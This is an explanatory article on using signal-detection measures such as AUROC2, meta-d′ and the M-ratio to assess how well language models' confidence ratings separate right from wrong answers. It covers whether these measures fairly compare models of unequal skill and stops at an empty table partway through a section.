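# Can signal-detection measures of self-monitoring fairly compare AI systems of unequal skill?

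## Scoring self-monitoring separately from skill

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and judge one's own thinking. Psychologists measure one part of it by asking people many questions, having them rate their confidence in each answer, and checking whether the ratings are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers now do the same with large language models. Suppose two models take the same two-choice test and rate their confidence after every answer. One gets 84% right and the other 69%. Which model's ratings better separate its right answers from its wrong ones?

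The more accurate system will usually seem better at self-monitoring too, so it is hard to tell whether it monitors itself better or is only better at the questions. Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, note that early psychologists such as Henmon compared people's confidence with their accuracy. Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner introduced the version based on signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions on uncertain evidence, in 1959. Maniscalco and Lau introduced the usual correction for skill, a measure called meta-d′, in 2012.

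Researchers mostly began applying these tools to language models in 2025 and 2026. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe the confidence measures for these models. A review by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), *Metacognition in LLMs*, describes several early uses. One group chose between systems by their meta-d′, another estimated meta-d′ by asking a system both for an answer and for a judgement of its own knowledge, and a third built a measure closely related to the skill-corrected score under a new name. *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice* gives a reason for the correction. Performance almost inevitably varies wherever people rely on automated decision-makers, so a measure of self-assessment has to allow for it.

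### Answers, ratings and AUROC2

The type 1 task is to answer the question, and the type 2 task is to judge whether one's own answer was right, which people usually do by giving a confidence rating. An AI system can write out a rating when asked (verbalised confidence), or the experimenter can derive one from the probabilities the system assigns to the words of its answer (token-probability confidence). Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than written ratings do, so a comparison that used token probabilities for one system and written ratings for another would be unfair.

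Signal detection theory treats both tasks as decisions on noisy evidence. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three systems sentences to classify as positive or negative in sentiment. On the theory, each sentence produces a single number, the evidence, which tends to be higher for positive sentences but varies from one sentence to the next. The result is two overlapping bell curves. The system answers "positive" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, the response criterion. Skill is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and its symbol is d′ ("d prime"). To estimate it, the experimenter needs the hit rate (here, the share of positive sentences that the system labels positive) and the false-alarm rate (the share of negative sentences that it labels positive):

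d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion of the area under the curve to its left.

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives an example with 60 trials that contain a signal and 60 that do not. The observer says "yes" on 47 of the signal trials, a hit rate of 0.783, and on 21 of the others, a false-alarm rate of 0.35. The z values are 0.784 and −0.385, so d′ is about 1.17. The same figures put the response criterion 0.385 standard deviations above the centre of the no-signal curve. The neutral point, halfway between the curves, is at about 0.58, so this observer leans towards "yes". Leaning further would raise both rates but leave d′ unchanged, provided the two curves have equal spread. Psychologists therefore prefer d′ to plain accuracy, which falls when somebody leans heavily towards one answer.

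Confidence can be placed on the same axis. Evidence close to the response criterion could easily have fallen on the other side, so confidence should be low there and rise with distance from the criterion. The points where the rating changes are the confidence criteria. A high/low scale has two, one on each side of the response criterion. The type 2 hit rate is the share of correct answers given with high confidence, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence.

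*Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* (Barrett, Dienes and Seth, 2013) shows why these two rates cannot simply be put into the formula for d′. The evidence behind correct answers and the evidence behind wrong ones do not follow the pair of bell curves that the formula assumes, and the result changes when an observer simply gives high ratings more readily.

The common alternative, AUROC2, makes no assumption about the shape of the curves. On a four-point scale, the experimenter first counts only a rating of 1 as low confidence, then 1 and 2, then 1 to 3, and calculates the type 2 hit and false-alarm rates each time. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives the type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and AUROC2 is the area under it. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly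 chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC2 of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI system from 2022, on multiple-choice questions.

### Calibration, bias, sensitivity and efficiency

AUROC2 depends only on the order of the ratings, while calibration depends on their level. A system is well calibrated if, for example, three quarters of the answers it rates at 75% are right. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives an example of how much the two measures can differ. System A gives 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC2 is 0.5 because all its ratings are equal, so a user looking for the wrong answers would do just as well picking at random. System B gets 80% right, and gives 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong.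 Its average confidence is 88%, which is eight points too high, but its AUROC2 is 1 and a user could find every error from the ratings.

AUROC2 measures metacognitive sensitivity, or how well confidence separates correct from wrong answers, without adjusting for skill. Metacognitive bias is a general tendency to give high or low confidence, whatever the answer. A system can be biased even on a scale where calibration has no meaning. For example, a rating of 3 out of 4 does not correspond to any particular share of correct answers, but a system can still give it too often. Fleming and Lau explain that the simple correlation between confidence and correctness, once a standard measure of sensitivity, changes with bias. In theory, bias does not affect AUROC2 as long as the ratings can still differ between answers.

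Scores that combine several of these properties also depend on skill. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It equals the variance of the outcomes, plus the calibration error, minus resolution (how much accuracy differs from one confidence level to another). For System A this is 0.09 + 0 − 0 = 0.09, and for System B it is 0.16 + 0.074 − 0.16 = 0.074. The variance depends only on accuracy. It is largest at 50% correct and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so a change in skill can change the Brier score even when calibration error and resolution stay the same.

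Metacognitive efficiency is a system's metacognitive sensitivity relative to what its skill makes possible. The usual score is the M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. An M-ratio of 1 means that the system's confidence is as informative as its skill allows.

All of these quantities describe how ratings relate to an answer key, and none requires the system to inspect its own internal states. Cacioli explicitly defines monitoring to mean only that some internal signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Token probability is a measure of fluency, and it needs no second process to inspect the one that produced the answer. Steyvers and Peters point out that language models may not separately evaluate their own internal states unless prompted to, and that they can seem to engage in metacognition without doing so. Liu and colleagues report a stronger view, that the apparent self-monitoring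 is a by-product of patterns in the training data. A high AUROC2 does not show which of these accounts is right. Fleming and Lau similarly warn that a person with a vivid hallucination will be confidently wrong, and that the resulting low sensitivity is no evidence that the person experienced nothing.

### Why a weaker system has less to work with

A system with no skill (d′ = 0) guesses between the two answers and gets half of them right by luck. Nothing in the evidence distinguishes the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, so confidence ratings cannot separate them, and metacognitive sensitivity must also be zero. As skill grows, more of the correct answers rest on strong evidence while the errors stay close to the response criterion, so confidence ratings can begin to distinguish correct answers from errors.

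Signal detection theory also gives the amount. An ideal observer is a hypothetical judge whose confidence uses all the evidence behind its choice, without added noise. The rates in the table below come from the formulas in Barrett and colleagues. They assume two curves of equal spread, a neutral response criterion, and an ideal observer that reports high confidence whenever the evidence lies more than one standard deviation from that criterion. The last column gives the AUROC2 the same observer would reach on a finely graded scale, which is the most its evidence allows.

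| d′ | Accuracy | Correct answers with high confidence | Wrong answers with high confidence | Best possible AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32% | 32% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 22% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 59% | 14% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 74% | 9% | 0.90 |

Every row describes the same judge following the same rule, and only the distance between the curves changes. So if the systems with 84% and 69% accuracy both monitored themselves perfectly, their AUROC2 scores would be 0.80 and 0.66. AUROC2 can even rank the worse self-monitor higher. If the stronger system scored 0.70, it would still beat the weaker one's 0.66, although the weaker system would be using all its evidence and the stronger one would be wasting a good part of its own.

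Servajean and Servajean conclude that, for AI systems, nobody can tell without d′ whether a difference in sensitivity reflects monitoring or just skill. Skill can differ greatly between systems. When they tested whether models could tell if the word "the" was missing from a sentence, GPT-5's d′ was 126% larger than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's and 130% larger than Mistral-Medium-2508's.

A judge that gathers more evidence after answering can exceed the ceiling in the table. AUROC2 also shifts with the response criterion, a result Fleming and Lau take from Galvin and colleagues. Two systems with equal d′ can therefore have different AUROC2 scores only because one answers "positive" more readily.

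The same arithmetic applies to a famous finding about people. Kruger and Dunning reported that the worst performers on a variety of tests misjudged their own performance the most, and concluded that incompetence makes people unable to notice it. Fleming and Lau reply that poor performers should give noisier ratings anyway, because their evidence is poorer. Kruger and Dunning could not tell from their data whether poor performers are also less efficient at self-monitoring, since a single overall self-rating does not separate bias from sensitivity.

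### A test of fairness

A fair score should be the same, within sampling error, for two systems with the same monitoring process but different skill. Nelson made this demand in 1984, asking that a measure of people's feeling of knowing have no built-in relation to how much they remember. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, adds that a measure should not depend on response bias or metacognitive bias, because people can change both at will and doing so should not change their measured ability. Barrett and colleagues say a good measure should depend on how much information is available for the confidence judgement and not on where the criteria lie.

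The test is hard to apply to real systems because nobody observes the monitoring process directly, and the training that makes a system more accurate may also change how it arrives at its confidence. A correlation between score and accuracy across a dozen systems therefore does not by itself show that the score is unfair, since the more accurate systems might really be better or worse at monitoring themselves.

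Rahnev distinguishes between two ways of changing a task's difficulty in human experiments. Raising the contrast of a picture makes the task easier but gives little reason to expect metacognitive ability to change. Adding extra demands makes the task harder and may also tax people's monitoring, so a change in score could reflect a real change in that ability. The best evidence on fairness comes from cases where skill changes but the monitoring process plausibly does not. Simulations can guarantee this because the researcher writes the confidence model, an explicit account of how evidence becomes a rating. Experiments that give the same people easier and harder versions of one task come close. Rahnev assessed 17 measures on human data and found many strong dependences on performance and no measure that was free of faults.

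Fairness in this sense is also different from usefulness. A doctor deciding which of a system's answers to double-check benefits from sensitivity whether it comes from skill or from self-monitoring. The system with 84% accuracy and an AUROC2 of 0.80 would be a better adviser than the one with 69% and 0.66, even though both are perfectly efficient. The doctor also needs good calibration, because people can easily misread the numbers from a badly calibrated system. An efficiency score leaves out calibration and whatever part of the stronger system's advantage comes from skill.

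## How meta-d′ and the M-ratio are calculated

The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, with both measured on the same trials. d′ is calculated from the answers alone. Meta-d′ is calculated from the confidence ratings, and is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for its ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the system's ratings do. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) gives the full calculation.

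### From counts to d′

The first step is to sort the trials by the correct answer, the answer given and the confidence rating, and to count them. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, has a made-up example with three confidence levels. These are Fleming's counts, relabelled for a task in which a system classifies sentences as negative or positive:

| Sentence | "Negative", rating 3 | "Negative", rating 2 | "Negative", rating 1 | "Positive", rating 1 | "Positive", rating 2 | "Positive", rating 3 |
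|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Positive | 3 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 27 | 89 |

The errors are the 16 "positive" answers in the first row and the 18 "negative" answers in the second. Only 4 of these 34 errors have the top rating, compared with 189 of the 298 correct answers, so the ratings carry some information about whether an answer is correct. Servajean and Servajean used a five-point scale in their experiments, which gives the same kind of table with 20 cells.

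The ratings play no part in d′. The system answered "positive" to 128 of the 146 positive sentences, a hit rate of 0.877, and to 16 of the 186 negative ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.086. The z values are 1.159 and −1.366, so d′ is about 2.52. The same two rates give the response criterion, measured from the point halfway between the two curves:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here c is about 0.10, a very slight lean towards "negative". Maniscalco and Lau prefer not to estimate d′ from all six columns by treating the confidence ratings as extra cut-offs. A d′ estimated that way would partly depend on how good the ratings are, and the M-ratio is supposed to compare d′ with the quality of the ratings.

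### The ratings an ideal observer would give

With 0 set halfway between the two curves, the negative curve is centred at −d′/2 and the positive curve at +d′/2. An ideal observer answers "positive" when the evidence exceeds c, then compares the same evidence with its confidence criteria to choose a rating. A three-point scale needs two confidence criteria on each side of c. These four criteria and c divide the evidence axis into six intervals, one for each column of the table.

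The next step is to work out how often each rating should occur. Take the positive sentences that the observer correctly calls "positive". Their evidence comes from the part of the positive curve to the right of c, which is a normal curve with its left side cut off. The share of these answers with a given rating is the area of that rating's slice divided by the whole area to the right of c. If a slice runs from a to b, and Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x, then

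P(rating | positive sentence, answer "positive") = [Φ(b − d′/2) − Φ(a − d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d′/2)]

For negative sentences that the observer wrongly calls "positive", the slices are the same but lie under the negative curve, so each −d′/2 becomes +d′/2. The calculation for "negative" answers is the same, but uses slices on the other side of c.

Maniscalco and Lau use an observer with d′ = 2, c = 0 and confidence criteria at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on each side, which makes a four-point scale. The positive curve has 84.1% of its area above 0 and 30.9% above 1.5, so 37% of correct "positive" answers should get the top rating. The negative curve has 15.9% of its area above 0 and 0.6% above 1.5, so 4% of wrong "positive" answers should get the top rating. The lowest rating should go to 18% of the correct answers and 58% of the wrong ones.

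The values of d′, c and the confidence criteria determine all these shares. To calculate meta-d′, one works backwards, looking for the d′ that would have produced the observed shares.

### Fitting meta-d′

Estimating meta-d′ from confidence ratings requires a decision about the response criterion, c. A poor self-monitor's ratings fit an ideal observer with a smaller d′, whose two curves are closer together, and it is not obvious where c should go when the curves move. Maniscalco and Lau hold the relative criterion, c′ = c/d′, fixed. Suppose a system has d′ = 3 and c = 1. The positive curve is centred at 1.5, so the criterion lies two thirds of the way from the midpoint between the curves to that centre. If the fit tries a meta-d′ of 1, the centre moves to 0.5. Leaving the criterion at 1 would put it far beyond the new centre and turn a moderate lean towards "negative" into an extreme one.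 Keeping c′ at 1/3 moves the criterion to 0.33, which is again two thirds of the way.

What remains to estimate is meta-d′ and the confidence criteria, which have to stay in order along the axis. With three ratings that makes five numbers, and with five ratings it makes nine. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which searches for the values that make the observed counts most probable. The quantity to maximise is

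log L = Σ n × log P

The sum runs over every cell of the table. For each cell, n is the count and P is the probability of the rating given the sentence type and the answer, taken from the slice calculation with meta-d′ in place of d′. Meta-d′ is therefore fitted only to how the ratings were spread among the right answers and among the wrong ones, not to how many answers were right. Accuracy still affects the calculation through c′ and the number of trials used to calculate each share.

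For the counts above, the best fit has a meta-d′ of about 2.33. Dividing this by the d′ of 2.52 gives an M-ratio of about 0.92.

This single meta-d′ covers both kinds of answer, but Maniscalco and Lau also describe a version that fits them separately. For the same counts, it would give a meta-d′ of about 2 for "negative" answers and about 3 for "positive" ones. With only 34 errors, the difference could easily be due to chance. But a system might be better at catching its mistakes after one answer than after the other, and the combined score would not show this.

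The fit also allows the confidence criteria to differ between the two answers, which can make meta-d′ disagree with AUROC2. With d′ = 2, c = 0 and high confidence beyond −1 and +1, an ideal observer gives high confidence on 59% of correct answers and 14% of wrong ones, as described earlier. If it moves those criteria to −1.5 and +0.76, it still gives high confidence on 14% of wrong answers but on only 54% of correct ones, so AUROC2 falls. Meta-d′ stays at 2 because the fit accounts for the change by moving the criteria. Maniscalco and Lau consider it an open question whether an observer that coordinates its two sets of ratings badly has worse metacognitive sensitivity or, as using meta-d′ assumes, is just using the scale differently.

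The equations assume that the two curves have equal spread. *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco's web page for the original code, recommends keeping this assumption in most cases. An earlier version of the code estimated the two spreads from the confidence ratings by default. Maniscalco and Lau later showed that unequal spreads and unequal self-monitoring for the two answers can produce nearly the same ratings, so researchers cannot tell them apart from ratings alone. To estimate the spreads independently, a researcher would have to shift the response criterion directly, for example by changing the rewards for each answer.

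### Two perfect self-monitors of unequal skill

The two ideal observers from earlier, with d′ = 1 and d′ = 3, illustrate the effect of the correction. Their response criterion is still at 0, and they give high confidence below −1 or above +1. The last column adds a third observer, which also has d′ = 3 but whose ratings are no more informative than those of the weaker observer.

| | Weaker, ideal | Stronger, ideal | Stronger, wasteful |
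|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 69.1% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Correct answers with high confidence | 44.6% | 74.1% | 44.6% |
| Wrong answers with high confidence | 21.7% | 9.3% | 21.7% |
| AUROC2 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Meta-d′ | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The calculation for the first column starts with the weaker observer's positive curve, which is centred at 0.5. Of this curve, 69.1% lies above 0 and 30.9% above 1, so 44.6% of the area above 0 is also above 1. For the negative curve, 30.9% lies above 0 and 6.7% above 1, so the corresponding share is 21.7%. With only two confidence levels, the type 2 ROC curve is two straight lines that meet at a point, and AUROC2 is (1 + 0.446 − 0.217)/2 = 0.61. On a finely graded confidence scale, AUROC2 would be the 0.66 given earlier.

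Suppose we fit meta-d′ to the weaker observer's ratings from 1,000 trials as if its d′ were unknown. A candidate value of 2 fits poorly wherever the confidence criteria are placed. Its best fit predicts high confidence on about 52% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, but the actual figures are 44.6% and 21.7%. A meta-d′ of 1, with the confidence criteria at −1 and +1, reproduces both figures exactly. Fitting the stronger observer's ratings in the same way gives a meta-d′ of 3. Each value equals the observer's d′, so both M-ratios are 1, although the AUROC2 scores differ by 0.21.

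The wasteful observer has the same two shares as the weaker one, so its meta-d′ is also 1. The two have equal metacognitive sensitivity, but the weaker observer is three times as efficient because its d′ is a third as large.

A fair measure should give this result, but the example is favourable because the observers follow the theory that the formula assumes and their shares are exact. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ also implies a particular confidence model, in which an inefficient system's ratings behave like those of an ideal observer with a fixed fraction of the system's d′. Nothing so far shows that real systems behave this way.

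### The Bayesian version

Fleming's program HMeta-d uses the same table and slices but estimates the M-ratio differently. Maximum likelihood gives one best value of meta-d′ for each participant, which the researcher then divides by d′. HMeta-d is Bayesian: it starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each M-ratio is before the data come in, and updates it with the counts. This gives a distribution of plausible M-ratios, and its spread shows how uncertain the estimate is. The program treats d′ as known, using a single value calculated from the answers, unless users choose to estimate it jointly.

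It is also hierarchical: it estimates a group's typical M-ratio and each participant's own M-ratio together, using data from the whole group to inform each estimate. Fleming works with the logarithm of the M-ratio, so that halving and doubling count as equally large changes, and chose a prior wide enough to cover 167 estimates from earlier perception experiments, all on people. For a single participant, Fleming considers maximum likelihood simpler, though the Bayesian fit still has the advantage of showing how uncertain the estimate is.

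Borrowing information through a hierarchical fit makes sense for twenty volunteers from one population, but is harder to justify for a handful of AI systems from different companies. The fit would pull the systems' M-ratios towards each other, most strongly for those with the least data, even though the comparison is meant to measure how much they differ. Fleming also warns against entering the individual estimates from such a fit into an ordinary significance test, because they are no longer independent.

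The two methods can also place the central criterion differently. Maniscalco and Lau's fit scales it with meta-d′ to keep c′ constant, while HMeta-d fixes it at the observed c. They place it identically if c is 0 or the M-ratio is 1. For the system with d′ = 3, c = 1 and meta-d′ = 1, Maniscalco and Lau's fit puts the criterion at 0.33 and HMeta-d leaves it at 1. The two programs can therefore give different M-ratios for the same ratings when a system favours one answer and monitors itself imperfectly, so a comparison should use one program throughout.

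The methods also differ in how they handle empty cells. A very accurate system may never give its top rating to a wrong answer, and such zeros can push a maximum-likelihood fit to extreme values. A common remedy is to add a small number to every cell, and Fleming added 0.25 when testing the older methods. On a five-point scale, this adds five imaginary trials. Half of them are errors, spread evenly over the ratings as if confidence carried no information. This barely changes the error count of a system with 500 real errors, but it adds a quarter to the count of a system with 10. HMeta-d leaves the zeros unchanged because its equations allow them, and its prior keeps the estimates within a sensible range, though having few errors still makes them less certain.

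Fleming tested HMeta-d on simulated groups of 20 participants with 400 trials each, and it recovered true M-ratios from 0.5 to 2. The simulated ratings came from the meta-d′ equations, so the test shows that HMeta-d estimates M-ratios well when those equations are right, but not whether they are right for people or AI systems.

### M-ratios below and above 1

Researchers usually interpret an M-ratio below 1 as a sign that information was lost between the answer and the confidence rating. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 as 70% efficiency, meaning that 30% of the evidence behind the decision is lost when the person judges their confidence. Servajean and Servajean apply the same interpretation to AI systems. They describe all three of their systems as suboptimal, with M-ratios above 0.5 but reliably below 1 on all three tasks. On this interpretation, an M-ratio above 1 means that the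 rating used information that the answer did not. For people, Fleming's examples of such information are hunches, further thought about the stimulus, and knowledge of other things that affect performance.

An M-ratio of 0.54 does not mean that 46% of any particular quantity was lost. Maniscalco and Lau simulated 10 million trials with d′ = 2, adding random noise to the evidence for the rating but not to the evidence for the answer. The noise had the same spread as the evidence itself, so the noisier evidence could still distinguish the two kinds of stimulus with a d′ of 2/√2, or 1.41, which is 71% of the original. But the fitted meta-d′ was 1.07, for an M-ratio of 0.54. Meta-d′ was lower than 1.41 because the answers still used the better evidence. The remaining mistakes were mostly cases where that evidence was misleading, and the rating used a noisier copy of it.

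Noise of this kind is only one possible cause. Maniscalco and Lau call meta-d′ "descriptive but not explanatory" because different processes can lead to the same value. A system could keep all its evidence and still use its confidence scale erratically, rating identical evidence 3 on one question and 4 on the next. Its M-ratio would fall below 1, and Fleming and Lau acknowledge that meta-d′ cannot distinguish this from noisier evidence. The cause matters in practice because averaging several ratings of the same answer might largely correct for an erratic scale but could not recover lost evidence.

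Rahnev therefore advises researchers not to assume that a value below 1 shows a loss of signal, or that a value above 1 shows a gain. Besides erratic confidence criteria, he points to experiments that mix easy and hard questions, which can inflate the score. A system could then exceed 1 without any extra information, or appear close to ideal despite being inefficient. He also notes that some researchers doubt whether people have separate systems for deciding and for judging confidence. If they don't, it makes little sense to say that a signal is lost between the two. This doubt applies at least as strongly to a language model that writes its answer and its confidence rating in a single reply.

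The M-ratio also varies by chance, so even a perfect self-monitor will score above 1 in some samples and below 1 in others. The made-up table gave 0.92, but its counts would be only slightly less probable if the true M-ratio were exactly 1. Dividing by a small d′ makes the error much larger. If meta-d′ is off by 0.2, the M-ratio changes by 0.1 for a system with d′ = 2, but by 1 for a system with d′ = 0.2. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, which corresponds to accuracy above about 69%.

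Rahnev still considers the M-ratio a good default measure. If two systems have M-ratios of 0.9 and 0.6 on the same questions, and the gap is larger than chance would produce, the second system's confidence ratings fall further short of what the equations predict from its skill. The M-ratio cannot show whether the second system has lost evidence, uses the rating scale erratically, or departs further from the equations' assumptions.

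## How far the M-ratio still depends on skill

The two ideal observers in the last section both had an M-ratio of 1, despite their very different skill. But an ideal observer loses no information between the answer and the rating. Real people and AI systems probably lose some, and the M-ratio is fair only if the same fault in monitoring lowers a weak system's score and a strong system's score by the same fraction.

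### Simulated observers with the same monitoring noise

Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, tested this with simulated observers that choose between two kinds of stimulus. The evidence x comes from one of two bell curves with spread σ, centred at −μ/2 and +μ/2. The observer turns it into the probability that the stimulus is of the second kind:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−μx/σ²))

The observer chooses the second kind if p is at least 0.5. Its confidence is 2 × |p − 0.5|, which runs from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. The rating it reports is a random value near this number, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers only values from 0 to 1. The width of the distribution sets the metacognitive noise, random error that affects the rating but not the answer. At the maximum width, every rating is equally likely, so the ratings carry no information.

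Guggenmos varied skill by changing σ and held metacognitive noise fixed, so the observers at each noise level had the same monitoring process. The simulation had 1,000 observers with 10,000 trials each for every combination of 100 skill levels and six noise levels, so chance had almost no effect on the results.

A fair score would stay the same across skill levels. The M-ratio does so in the two extreme cases, staying at 1 with no noise and at 0 with random ratings. Between these extremes, it drops towards 0 as skill (d′) approaches 0, and it declines slightly once d′ exceeds about 2. Other noise distributions gave much the same curve.

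The formula for p suggests why. The noise has a fixed size on the scale from 0 to 1, but the spread of the true confidence values depends on skill. Evidence one standard deviation from the response criterion justifies a confidence of only 0.10 when d′ = 0.2, 0.76 when d′ = 2, and 0.96 when d′ = 4. At d′ = 0.2, strong and weak evidence produce almost the same confidence, so the noise hides the difference. At d′ = 4, evidence twice as strong justifies 0.999, so most values crowd together near the top of the scale and the noise can hide the differences again.

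The difference score, meta-d′ minus d′, did much worse. An observer that rates its confidence at random has a meta-d′ of 0 whatever its skill, so its difference score is −1 if d′ is 1 and −3 if d′ is 3. The more skilled observer therefore appears three times as bad at monitoring itself, even though both rate at random. Guggenmos advises against using the difference score to measure efficiency.

Noise could also enter through the evidence for the answer. Guggenmos cites a simulation by Bang, Shekhar and Rahnev in which the M-ratio rose as this evidence got noisier. Bang and colleagues also trained people on a visual task for several days to reduce the noise in their perception. As the simulation predicted, metacognitive efficiency fell during the training. Taken at face value, the lower score would mean practice had made people worse at judging their own answers.

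### People who differ in skill

Guggenmos then looked for the same pattern in the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. It held 145 studies at the time, and those with two-choice tasks included 6,912 people. The main estimates use only the 1,757 people who had at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5. Guggenmos fitted a straight line relating each score to d′, allowing for differences between studies and between types of task.

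| Score | Change per unit of d′ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| M-ratio | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| M-ratio, with extreme values moved to 0 or 1.6 | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| M-ratio, hierarchical estimate | −0.19 | 0.05 |
| Logarithm of the M-ratio | +0.01 | 0.02 |
| Difference score | −0.17 | 0.02 |

A slope of −0.08 means that each extra unit of d′ lowers the M-ratio by 0.08, about a tenth of the database's typical value of 0.8. Going from 69% to 93% accuracy adds two units of d′ and would lower the M-ratio by 0.16. That is small next to the effect of skill on AUROC2, but large enough to matter when comparing two AI systems with M-ratios of, say, 0.75 and 0.85.

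Calculating d′ and the M-ratio from the same trials would produce a negative slope even if none existed, because d′ is the denominator of the M-ratio. Suppose two people both have a true d′ of 1.5 and a meta-d′ of 1.2, so that both have an M-ratio of 0.8. If their measured d′ values are 1.8 and 1.2 by chance, their M-ratios come out at 0.67 and 1.0, and the person who seems more skilled also seems less efficient. Guggenmos avoided this by dividing each person's trials into two interleaved halves and calculating d′ from one half and the efficiency score from the other. Chance error in d′ then has no effect on the efficiency score. The remaining error in d′ tends to flatten a fitted line, so the true slopes may be somewhat steeper than those in the table.

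The hierarchical estimate, from Fleming's method, had the steepest slope, which is another reason for caution about applying it to a group of AI systems with very different skill.

Taking the logarithm of the M-ratio probably doesn't remove its dependence on skill, although it seems to. The logarithm keeps people in the same order, except for the few whose scores Guggenmos raised to 0.1 because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. So if skilled people rank lower on the M-ratio, they also rank lower on its logarithm. When Guggenmos pooled everyone and compared only the rankings, the M-ratio had a weak but statistically significant negative correlation with d′ (−0.073, P = 0.003). The flat line may therefore result more from the long tail of very low values that the logarithm creates than from removing the effect of skill. Guggenmos says that it would take more data to conclude that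 there is no relationship.

### The same people on easy and hard trials

Comparing different people leaves open the possibility that skilled people really monitor themselves differently. Rahnev instead compared easy and hard trials from the same people. The study covers 17 measures and six datasets, all from perception experiments with two possible answers, and uses three of the datasets to test the effect of skill. In one, 20 people judged the tilt of a striped pattern at three levels of contrast, with 2,800 trials each. In the other two, 466 and 484 people judged which of two squares contained more dots, with 210 trials each. Rahnev split the dot trials at the median difficulty into an easy and a hard half.

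Five of the 17 measures don't correct for skill: meta-d′, AUROC2, two kinds of correlation between confidence and correctness, and the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers. Rahnev corrected each in two ways. One divides the observed value by the value signal detection theory predicts from the person's answers, and the other subtracts the predicted value. For meta-d′, these corrections give the M-ratio and the difference score. The two remaining measures estimate metacognitive noise from an explicit model of confidence.

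The table gives the average effect of moving from hard to easy trials as Cohen's d, a difference measured in standard deviations. A fair measure would have a d of 0.

| Measure | Uncorrected | Divided by prediction | Prediction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Rank correlation (gamma) | 2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Pearson correlation (phi) | 1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
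| Difference in average confidence | 1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 |

Division removes most of the effect of skill from all five measures, but it overcorrects slightly. All five ratios were lower on easier trials in all three datasets, and nine of these 15 differences were statistically significant. The M-ratio's difference was significant only in the dataset with 484 people. Subtraction overcorrects more, with significant differences in all 15 comparisons. The two noise measures depend on skill about as weakly as the ratios do.

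Guggenmos's slope comes from comparing different people. Rahnev's result for the M-ratio has the same direction but comes from comparing people with themselves, which makes it less likely that the slope only reflects real differences in monitoring between more and less skilled people.

An effect of −0.18 standard deviations may not be a small bias in M-ratio units, because the standard deviation includes measurement error and each score in the two dot experiments rests on only about 105 trials. Rahnev acknowledges that noisy measures look less dependent on skill for this reason, though 16 of the 17 measures are about equally precise, so the comparison between them is mostly fair. An AI system can answer many thousands of questions, which shrinks the random error but not the bias. The same bias would then span many standard errors and would look like a real difference between systems in a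 significance test.

### The confidence model hidden in the formula

Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner (2023) showed in *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* that the M-ratio depends on a theory of where confidence ratings come from. Its equations match one particular confidence model, in which the rating and the answer are based on separate samples of evidence. This dependence is easy to overlook because meta-d′ is defined only by which ideal observer would produce the ratings.

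In this confidence model, a system classifies a sentence as "positive" or "negative" by drawing evidence from the usual pair of curves, which are d′ apart. It then discards that evidence and draws again for the rating, from a pair of curves that are meta-d′ apart, repeating the draw until the new evidence falls on the same side of the criterion as its answer. The distance of this new evidence from the criterion sets the rating. The first evidence affects the rating only by determining the answer.

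This is what the slice calculation describes, because it doesn't link the rating to the strength of the evidence behind the answer. For an ideal observer, rating the original evidence produces the same shares as rating a fresh draw from the same cut-off curve, so the M-ratio is 1 with or without the link. The two accounts give different results only when monitoring is imperfect, which is the case the M-ratio is meant to measure.

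Rausch and colleagues simulated ratings from this confidence model and found that the M-ratio did not change with skill, the response criterion or the confidence criteria. Under each of five other confidence models, the M-ratio depended on skill and both kinds of criteria in at least some settings. When they used settings estimated from real experiments, the correlations ranged from negligible to very large.

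The worked cases in the next table show how the effect can vary so much. They apply the meta-d′ equations to five confidence models on a high/low scale, with curves of equal spread and a neutral response criterion. Within each row, only skill changes, and the monitoring process stays the same in some reasonable sense.

| How the rating arises | M-ratio at d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
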